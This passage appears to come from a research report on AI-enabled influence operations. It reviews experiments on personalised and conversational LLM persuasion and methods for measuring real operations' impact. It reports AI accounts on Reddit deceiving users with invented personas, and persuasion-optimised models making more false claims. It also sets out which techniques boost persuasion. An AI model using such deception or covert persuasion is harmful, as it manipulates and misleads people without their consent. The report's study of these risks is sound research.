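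In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave each American participant a bonus of ten cents to keep or divide among six cancer charities, each represented by a short social media post. Two of the posts were general, two suited the participant's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and two suited a different kind of person. GPT-4.5 wrote one post in each pair and a person wrote the other.

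In the first experiment, with 658 participants, wrongly personalised posts raised less money than general ones, and correctly personalised posts raised no more. In the second, with 642 participants, a correctly personalised post received 13.7% of the bonus on average, a general one 11.1% and a wrongly personalised one 11.0%. Correct personalisation therefore raised about a quarter of a cent more per post than a general message, and wrong personalisation made almost no difference.

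Caffier and colleagues think personalisation worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. That can explain only part of the change, since the AI posts were the same in both experiments. In the second experiment, participants rated the general AI posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, the correctly personalised ones 4.93 and the wrongly personalised ones 4.55. These ratings suggest that correct personalisation did not make the AI posts more persuasive, while wrong personalisation made them somewhat less so. The researchers advise charities with unreliable data to use general appeals, and the same reasoning applies to an operator who has inferred people's traits from their posts.

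LSE Impact of Social Sciences' *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers predicted which climate messages each person would like or dislike. Targeted messages were not unusually persuasive, but support for climate protection fell more sharply among people who saw messages they were predicted to dislike. An operation that wanted to divide a public, as the Internet Research Agency (IRA) did, might find such a reaction more useful than persuasion.

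Few of these experiments are similar enough to combine. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched five databases in May 2025 for experiments that compared AI with human persuaders. Seven met their criteria, with 17,422 participants, and on average AI and people were about equally persuasive. Only one of the seven explicitly tested personalisation, and it used live debates instead of one-way messages, so the meta-analysis provides no average effect for one-way tailored messages. This is partly because the criteria excluded experiments without human persuaders, such as the one by Hackenburg and Margetts.

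### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Participants in these experiments knew they were in a study, and most had reported their own traits. Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to a real operation when they spent about four months posting AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The topics ranged from the aggressiveness of pit bulls to whether living with one's parents could solve the housing crisis, according to All Things Considered (2025).

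People on the forum who decide that a comment has changed their view award its writer a "delta". The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas.

For the personalised comments, a language model estimated a poster's sex, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning from their earlier writing on Reddit, and another model wrote a reply to suit that person. Other posters got either a general reply or one from a model trained to imitate comments that had earned deltas. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's unpublished draft, reports success rates of about 18% for personalised replies, 17% for general ones, 9% for the imitations and 3% for human commenters.

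The lead over human commenters is striking, but the evidence that personalisation helps is a gap of one percentage point, 18% against 17%. Even if the team had used each kind of reply in a third of the 1,783 comments, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about two times in three. The rates are also hard to reconcile with the total, since 137 deltas for 1,783 comments is less than 8%. Presumably the draft counted posts instead of comments, or left some out.

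The forum's members had not agreed to take part, and they learned of the experiment only after it had ended. Some of the AI accounts used invented personal histories, and one claimed to be a rape survivor. The moderators warned of "further intrusion by researchers" in a statement quoted by The Washington Post (2025). Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told the newspaper that he felt violated. He had given up most other social media because it was hostile, and had joined the forum because its rules kept discussion civil.

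After the backlash, the team dropped the study, and the moderators' link to the draft required permission to open. Other researchers therefore cannot check how the team chose the posts or counted the deltas. The setting is unusual because people on Change My View have asked to hear opposing arguments. They can award a delta to a comment that seriously challenged their view without overturning it, and a delta does not show whether they still felt the same a week later.

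### Why the studies disagree

The experiments that compared tailored messages with general ones had little else in common. The table also includes Simchon and colleagues, who had no general message, to show how their comparison differed.

| Study | People | Traits used | Tailored message compared with | Outcome measured | Gain from matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Over 5,000 | One to four characteristics | Best of many tested adverts | Support for a policy | Yes, but no more with extra traits |
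| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | 297 | Most distinctive personality trait | Untested general advert | Ratings and stated willingness to pay | For one product of two |
| Simchon and colleagues | About 2,850 | Openness | Less well-matched adverts | Ratings | Very small |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | One to nine facts about the reader | Untested general argument | Support for a policy | None detected |
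| Caffier and colleagues | 1,300 | Age, sex, politics and religiosity | Untested general appeal | Small donations | In one experiment of two |

A weak general message makes tailoring look more effective, which may have inflated the result for the Rome adverts. But this can't explain all the disagreement between the studies, because Tappin and colleagues used the strongest general message of any of them and still found a gain. They also knew more about what worked, because their model chose adverts using the measured reactions of thousands of people, while GPT-4's messages relied on a guess about what would persuade, say, a middle-aged Republican teacher. If the guess is wrong, the tailored message isn't the best one for that segment.

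People are also bad at guessing which messages will persuade. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that young, highly political campaign staff assume that what works on them will work on swing voters, and that campaigns probably miss a good deal of persuasive effect when they choose adverts. If so, testing several general messages on a few hundred people may help an operator more than collecting data on everyone's personality.

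Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the Rome adverts, argued in a published letter that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected to find no advantage from tailoring, because their experiment used simple demographic facts instead of psychological characteristics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) called this "puzzling", since decades of research connect party, age and race with political attitudes. They added that campaigns can get such facts but rarely have psychological profiles. But they agreed that their experiment had tailored the messages only slightly, and that richer data might work better.

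Matching messages to psychological traits has not been reliable either. Matching on openness worked in several of the experiments, and matching on extraversion worked in most of those by Matz and colleagues, but matching on agreeableness or neuroticism showed no benefit. An operator would also have to estimate these traits, whereas the psychologists measured them with a questionnaire.

Matching tends to look more effective when people rate a message's persuasiveness than when researchers measure what people think or do. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one version of an advert, matching raised its rated persuasiveness but had no significant effect on how much people said they would pay or donate. Simchon and colleagues defend ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which rated persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, but a correlation of that size leaves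 more than 80% of the variation unexplained. In the two donation experiments, ratings correlated with actual donations at only 0.34 and 0.38.

Sample size also matters, because the gain from targeting is a difference between two messages that both work. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points, an experiment needs about this many people in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

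Here σ is the standard deviation of people's attitudes. If σ is 25 points on a 100-point scale, an experiment needs about 1,100 people per group to show that a message moves people by 3 points. It needs about 9,800 per group to show that a tailored message beats a general one by 1 point, and about 39,000 to show the half-point gain in the bus-lane example. Hackenburg and Margetts ran one of the largest of these experiments, and only about 1,400 of their participants read the general argument. Smaller experiments can detect only large differences, so the gains they report are likely overestimates.

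## What personalisation adds to persuasion by conversation

Hackenburg and Margetts tested one-way messages, for which GPT-4 had to predict what would persuade each reader. Giving it facts about the reader did not detectably make the messages more persuasive. In a conversation, people reveal their objections as they talk. Suppose a shopkeeper tells a chatbot that she opposes the town's new bus lane because her customers will have nowhere to park. The model receives the whole exchange before each reply, so it can address parking rather than traffic jams, which she never mentioned. If she answers that the nearest car park is always full, the following reply can address that too. The model can do this without being given her age, party or occupation.

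A model adapts somewhat to a person's replies in any conversation, with or without a profile of that person. To measure what a profile adds, researchers have to compare conversations that use one with conversations that don't. If they compared profile-based conversations with a fixed message instead, they would also attribute to the profile any effect of adapting to the replies.

### What conversation adds without a profile

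*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part, and the experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants were paid after two exchanges, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

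A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) further than reading a 200-word argument it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). Adaptation may not explain all of this, since a nine-minute conversation can also contain far more argument than 200 words. An earlier American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interaction was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message, but a three-point difference was easier to detect in the British sample.

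### Debating GPT-4 with and without a profile

The study people most often cite for the power of personalised AI is much smaller. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant and argued a side assigned at random, with four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's sex, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and immediately after the debate.

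The researchers measured persuasion in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Compared with human opponents who had no personal facts, GPT-4 with the facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2%. Leaving out ties, it was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9%, and humans with the facts lowered them by 15.7%, but either difference could have been due to chance.

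Isolating the effect of the profile requires a different comparison, between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The ratio is 1.812 to 1.219, or 48.7% higher odds with the facts. The paper originally reported this difference as statistically significant (*P* = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The correct value is *P* = 0.07, and the plausible range runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher. They now write that the comparison cannot establish on its own that personalisation gives GPT-4 an advantage.

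Participants in the debates were told which side to argue, and in every condition except GPT-4 with the personal facts, they tended to end up more committed to that side. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from participants hardening less in their assigned views, rather than from more of them changing sides. On the topics where opinions were strongest, its lead over human opponents was not statistically significant.

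### Personalisation compared with other sources of persuasive power

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using personal information. The simplest gave the model the participant's starting score and their written explanation of it. Another trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age, sex and party. The third used a second model to choose among possible replies based on all of this information. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

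Other changes had larger effects:

| Change | Added persuasive effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |
| Conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
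| Selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The average effect was 8.34 points with an instruction simply to be persuasive and 10.60 points with the instruction to use facts. Two techniques that depend on fitting the argument to the listener did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out people's experiences through sympathetic questions.

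The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade most, and used that reply. This raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama is open-weight, so an influence operation could use a model like this. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect.

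The figure for computing power is an average across all the models. Among the models that AI companies had already trained for conversation, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive, as the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests.

### How both results can hold

The corrected debate result and the British one are compatible. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues put GPT-4's lead with the personal facts at 0.36 points on their five-point scale, or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If the gap between GPT-4 with and without the facts scales in proportion, it would be about 6 points, with a plausible range from roughly −0.4 to 12.5. The British estimate of 0.43 points lies inside that range. With about 150 people in each group that debated GPT-4, the experiment could not have distinguished a gain of half a point from no gain.

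The two settings may also really differ in how much personalisation helps. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so it had to pick its arguments, and a few facts about the person might have helped it choose. In the British experiments, the models could make many arguments and respond to the ones people took up. The simplest British profile contained people's starting opinions and their reasons for them, which many would have given in the conversation anyway. Neither study can show how much these differences mattered.

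### More claims, and fewer of them true

How persuasive facts were depended mainly on how many there were. Across the British experiments, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. A language model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

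The share of accurate claims fell as the models became more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Selecting the most persuasive replies from open-weight models lowered accuracy by a further 2.2 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of everything they tested would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among those who started out opposed. Conversations using this combination averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average conversation. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

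The false claims do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. An operator would therefore gain little from telling a model to lie. But an operator who only wanted persuasive conversations would still end up spreading falsehoods. Models made more persuasive probably became less accurate because they ran out of true claims or because their claims were less carefully checked.

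### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports similar experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. The final ratings of people who had talked to opposing models differed by 2.9 points in the United States (2,306 people), 10.0 in Canada (1,530) and 9.9 in Poland (2,118). Each difference combines the effects of both models. In Canada, one model moved people 4.6 points towards Mark Carney and the other moved people 5.2 points towards Pierre Poilievre.

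Americans were harder to persuade about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris because they had already made up their minds. A statistical model based mainly on people's earlier preferences explained 94% of the variation in Americans' final preferences, compared with 79% in Canada and Poland. Lin and colleagues also tested persuasion on a proposal to legalise some psychedelic drugs, shortly before Massachusetts voted on it. Among 193 people without extreme views on the proposal, those who talked to an AI model arguing for it ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked to one arguing against. For an operation choosing between countries, how settled opinion is on the subject probably matters more than nationality.

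In the Polish experiment, removing personalisation reduced the 9.9-point effect by 1.6 points, a difference that could have been chance. The estimate was imprecise, ranging from a 6.0-point reduction to a 2.9-point increase. Removing facts and evidence reduced the effect by 7.7 points. Without facts, the model arguing for Karol Nawrocki moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent, Rafał Trzaskowski.

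Personalisation may have mattered more for turnout. The model arguing for Trzaskowski made his supporters 4.4 points more likely to say they would vote, and this gain disappeared without personalisation. Nawrocki's supporters did not show this pattern, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, as Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, told Science in Poland. When the team contacted the American participants again weeks later, about a third of the original shift remained, according to PsyPost.

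### Against expert persuaders

A model can be more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than a skilled one. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited the best human persuaders they could find and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Participants rated their views on UK policies before and after a text conversation, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

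| Human persuaders | Their effect, in percentage points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a second experiment, for which 43 debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

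Speed explains most of the AI's lead. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The researchers suggest that making more claims may make a person more likely to come across the argument that suits them. If so, making many claims partly substitutes for profiling the person. The AI's lead was also statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups they examined, which leaves less to gain from treating each group differently.

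In another experiment, the AI and the canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, in the longest follow-up of the experiments described here. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The follow-ups suggest that a single conversation has a small effect by the end of a year.

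### Against campaign adverts

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI conversations with adverts, a political campaign's usual alternative, in surveys of 19,145 people. In August 2025, some participants watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges, while others discussed the subject with one of four models. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the conversations raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the conversations moved 13.6% of people, against an estimated 5.9% for an advert. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers estimated the advert's effect by adjusting a result from an earlier study.

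Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model on both issues. The instruction to use facts, copied from the British experiments, made little difference to three of the models and reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7, so the best prompt evidently depends on the model. A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and the researchers conclude that frontier models now outperform standard campaign adverts. They measured opinions immediately afterwards, so it is unclear whether the effect of the conversations or that of the video lasts longer. The conversations also took far more of people's time.

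### From changing minds to signing petitions

The people behind influence operations often want their audience to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, a persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers recorded signatures only during the session, so they did not measure whether people stayed involved.

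The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not tend to produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, the experiments could have detected only a strong correlation, above about 0.5 in the first and 0.7 in the second. But the ranking of techniques also suggests that the link is weak. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. A mixture of all the techniques added the most, 23.7 points.

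Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. An operation that wanted signatures or a crowd could therefore gain a good deal from knowing who already agreed with it, even if tailoring the wording to each person added nothing.

### Signals that people don't know they are giving

A profile can also include someone's physical reactions during the conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two conversations, the model received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size after each turn. The researchers told participants about this only halfway through.

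Before people were told about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of those with sensing and 26% of those without, and the average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. After the disclosure, the gap in ratings narrowed from 1.42 points to 0.33, but the disclosure always came at the midpoint, so fatigue may explain the change.

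These effects are much larger than those of ordinary profiles, but they come from 24 people whose opinions the researchers measured immediately afterwards. The researchers also told the model to judge the person's state and adapt its tone, but only in the condition where it received heart-rate and pupil data. Wei and colleagues therefore cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the instruction. An operation posting on X or Telegram would have no heart-rate or pupil data.

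### A short warning

A warning about chatbots did better than the pop-up warnings, which had not removed the advantage of adverts matched to personality. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, by Orchinik and Rand (2026), tested it in two experiments with 3,208 American participants. Before talking to a model, some of them read a few sentences explaining that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The models then argued about housing policy in one experiment and about one of 15 political questions in the other.

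Without the warning, people moved an average of 8.4 points towards the model's position. The warning reduced this movement by 48% (plausible range 37% to 59%). Also telling people which side the model would take did not detectably reduce it further. The warning did not significantly lower people's general trust in AI. Orchinik and Rand measured opinions only at the end of the conversation, so their results don't show whether the warning would still work a week later.

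### Conversations that nobody agreed to

Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects in the election experiments may not carry over to real politics. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which could have put them on their guard. If so, a covert operation might be more persuasive. In the contest with human experts, participants did not know whether they were talking to an AI, and the AI still persuaded them. Warnings about chatbots may also do little for people who think they are talking to another person.

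Payment matters more, because it gave participants a reason to read what the model wrote and answer it. A stranger who gets a message about a bus lane can ignore it. If a conversation is 41% more persuasive than a fixed message, as with GPT-4o, it has a greater total effect only if at least 71 people complete it for every 100 who would have read the message. Few operations could expect that from strangers. People did argue with the University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit, but on a forum whose members had asked to hear opposing views.

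An operator posing as a person also has to write like one, and a 294-word reply in under a second would give most personas away. When limited to human length and speed, the AI was no more persuasive than a coached debater, though still far more persuasive than an ordinary online worker. A model can also hold many conversations at once. Seven short replies would cost less than 10 cents at the November 2026 price of GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with between 33 cents and $2.22 for fourteen minutes of a Russian operator's time at the wages reported earlier.

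None of these experiments tested how a profile might help before the conversation starts. It could help an operator decide whom to approach, which group to join and what to say first, and those choices could matter more than the 0.43 points it adds once someone is talking. An existing relationship might help even more. The exiled Iranian network that impersonated an activist could draw on one, whereas almost everyone in the experiments had a single conversation with a stranger.

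## How the effect of AI-enabled influence is measured, and what the measures miss

Experiments measure how much a message influences its readers. Investigators of real operations can rarely measure this, so they publish what they can count, such as articles, accounts and views.

Suppose a council uses a language model to write a leaflet about the number 14 bus and prints 10,000 copies. The output is the 10,000 copies, and the reach is the 3,000 people who read one. If the share of readers who take the bus is 2 percentage points higher than among similar people who never saw the leaflet, the persuasive effect is that difference, or 60 extra passengers. Uplift is what the model added to any of these results. If the council's staff would have written an equally good leaflet themselves, using the model saved them an afternoon of work but did not increase the number of passengers.

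Output is the easiest of these to measure. Measuring persuasive effect requires a comparison group, which published accounts of real operations almost never have. Measuring uplift requires comparing the operation with a version that didn't use AI. Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operator's work, but it sees only the version with AI and has to estimate what the operator would have done without it. DCWeekly allows a rare direct comparison because its operators published for months before they adopted a model. After they adopted it, the site published more articles, but they showed no measured gain in persuasiveness.

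*Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from the French business school think tank SKEMA Publika, sets a stricter standard. It argues that researchers can assess digital influence rigorously only as a change in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. Platform metrics are useful only as far as they help estimate that change. Hardly any published case meets this standard, and the most widely used rating scale is not designed to meet it.

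### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale in 2020, when he worked at the network-analysis firm Graphika. He wanted investigators to be able to compare operations as soon as they found them, using evidence that other people could check. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines the six categories. The examples in this table follow a false rumour that a town's hospital is about to close:

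| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Parents share the rumour in a Facebook group |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The parents also share it on TikTok, or cyclists and traders pick it up on Facebook |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Parents, cyclists and traders share it on Facebook, TikTok and X |
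| Four | Mainstream media | A newspaper reports the closure as news |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates and other prominent people | A candidate for mayor repeats it |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The health authority changes its plans |

An operation moves to a higher category when investigators find its content on a new platform, in a new community or in the mainstream press, or find someone prominent repeating it. Audience size does not directly affect the category. A video with 60,000 views inside one community can stay in Category One, while an article reprinted by a newspaper with 5,000 readers can reach Category Four. Dark Clark reached Category Five after one Polish politician took up its story. Under Brookings' wording of the top category, a call for violence qualifies on its own, however few people see it.

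Nimmo deliberately left belief out of the Breakout Scale. According to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*, a video interview, the scale lets analysts assess an operation without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people it targeted. Investigators usually don't know what the operators wanted and have no audience to survey. Spread is a reasonable guide to how much opportunity an operation had to influence people, but a story that a politician repeats would get the same rating whether the listeners were mostly supporters who already believed it or were all undecided.

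The scale is a particularly poor measure of targeted operations. An operator who used a single Facebook group to reach every undecided voter in a marginal constituency, and nobody else, would have targeted almost perfectly but would be rated only Category One. If the message also spread to football fans on X and gardeners on TikTok, the rating would rise even though the targeting had got worse.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the related criticism that the scale works for operations meant to make content go viral, but not for those that depend on joining communities, talking to individuals or shaping the information inside AI models. It quotes Anthropic's April 2025 statement that operations built on relationships need new frameworks, and proposes one that would also assess uplift.

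EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares six frameworks and separates potential impact, which analysts infer from reach and engagement, from effective impact, meaning changes in attitudes or actions. Most of the frameworks blur the two, and all of them involve some speculation about cause and effect. EU DisinfoLab's own Impact-Risk Index, which rates individual hoaxes, treats large-scale translation and AI-run personas as amplifying impact. That may be sensible for deciding which hoax to deal with first, but using the index as evidence that AI makes hoaxes more influential would be circular, because the index already assumes this.

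### Stop News

A rating can depend on a single piece of evidence. Stop News was a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, whose websites posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. In October 2024 OpenAI put it in Category Three, largely because several British websites seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws in the British sites to add articles without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) lowered the rating to Category Two.

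Under either explanation, the articles had been on the same British websites, where visitors could have read them. After the new research, there was no longer evidence that a real community had chosen to spread them. Neither rating was based on a count of the articles' readers.

The same update gives unusually full audience figures. By 2025 the operators were making short French-language news videos with an AI-generated presenter, using tools from more than one company. Their main Africa-focused X account had 172 followers, and its most successful post had four retweets. Fifty videos on YouTube had about 255,000 views in total, and each of the 56 on TikTok had between 87 and 63,300. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the YouTube videos or that the media had cited them, so the views did not raise the rating. It is unclear how many of the viewers lived in the African countries the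 videos were about.

### Operations missing from the record

Each AI company sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI could read the Stop News scripts but could not confirm which company's software had produced the presenter. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no record with any AI company. A social network may still find their accounts, but it sees only the finished posts and may be unable to tell whether a model wrote them, or which one.

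The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September 2026 report covers the most notable and novel activity it has found, rather than typical misuse. A reader who treats these cases as representative will overestimate how inventive the average operation is.

Early bans can make operations look less effective than they would have been. When Anthropic banned the account that was classifying Iranians' posts, the product was still at a pilot stage, so its lack of an audience is weak evidence of how it would have done. The record also omits operations that nobody catches, which probably include some of the most effective.

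Changes in the published ratings are hard to interpret. OpenAI's report of October 2026 covered two operations, rated Four and Five. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence*, notes that these were the first the company had considered high-impact. Nobody knows how many operations there were in total, so the reports cannot show whether operators became more successful or OpenAI became better at finding successful operations.

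Operators' own files could fill some of the gaps, but staff often write them to impress a client or a superior. This makes the claims of GoLaxy and Dark Clark hard to trust. Brookings reports that even practitioners find their impact hard to measure. Leaked files are therefore better evidence of what operators did and spent than of what they achieved.

### From an experiment to an electorate

An experiment may show that a message shifts its readers' views by 3 points. To estimate the effect on an election, researchers also need to know how many voters would see the message and how much of the shift would last.

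Take a country with 10 million voters, of whom 2% see the message. Suppose that a movement of 3 points means that three readers in every hundred change sides, and that 40% of this change lasts, roughly the share of GPT-4o's effect that remained after a month in the British experiments. The number of people who change their minds and stay changed is:

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.03 \times 0.40 = 2{,}400$$

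The first assumption is a simplification because most of the experiments measured average movement on a 0-to-100 scale. An average of 3 points can also mean that many people shifted slightly and few changed sides.

A change of 2,400 people moves national opinion by 0.024 percentage points. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, more than a hundred times as large. Researchers could in principle compare two whole populations, one that the operation had targeted and one that it had left alone. On a question that divides people evenly, the standard deviation is 50 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, the formula used earlier for comparing two messages gives the number of people needed in each group:

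$$n \approx \frac{15.7 \times 50^2}{0.024^2} \approx 68{,}000{,}000$$

That is almost seven times the country's electorate. An effect of this size could not show up in any election result or national poll, so the lack of a visible swing is not evidence against it.

Comparing people who saw the message with people who didn't is far more practical. The lasting effect among those who saw it is 1.2 points (40% of 3 points), and detecting that takes about 27,000 people in each group. The required sample is 2,500 times smaller because the 98% of voters who never saw the message no longer dilute the result.

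Comparing people who saw a message with people who did not measures its effect only if exposure was random. If a rumour about a hospital mostly reaches people who already distrust the health authority, they will be more distrustful than everyone else whether or not the rumour had any effect. Surveying more people does not solve this problem.

### How much depends on exposure

The same arithmetic shows which improvements would help an operator most:

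| Case | People who stay changed |
|---|---|
| Original example | 2,400 |
| Message moves readers by 3.43 points instead of 3 | 2,744 |
| Only 15% of the effect lasts | 900 |
| Ten times as many people see the message | 24,000 |

The extra 0.43 points in the second case came from personalisation in the British conversations. About 15% of AI's effect on attitudes remained five to ten months after the contest with expert persuaders.

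*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay from December 2025, argues that an ordinary message with a huge audience will usually have more total effect than a brilliant one with an ordinary audience. Successful content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content does, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Most studies nevertheless show people messages and measure only how persuasive the messages are.

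An operator with 172 followers would therefore gain far more from finding readers than from tailoring its messages better. Targeting can still be useful, since an operator may want to reach a particular group rather than the largest possible audience.

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will still consume little political news however much AI produces, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. They think AI will matter most by making monitoring and production easier for groups that previously lacked the capacity, and possibly by letting states that control AI development embed their preferred narratives in the models. Those narratives would reach even people who consume little political news, because people already bring their questions to chatbots.

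### Who saw the Internet Research Agency's tweets

The strongest published study of a real operation's effect on voters concerns the Internet Research Agency, which had no language models. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 election campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their timelines. It found no meaningful relationship between the number of the agency's posts in a person's timeline and changes in their attitudes, polarisation or voting.

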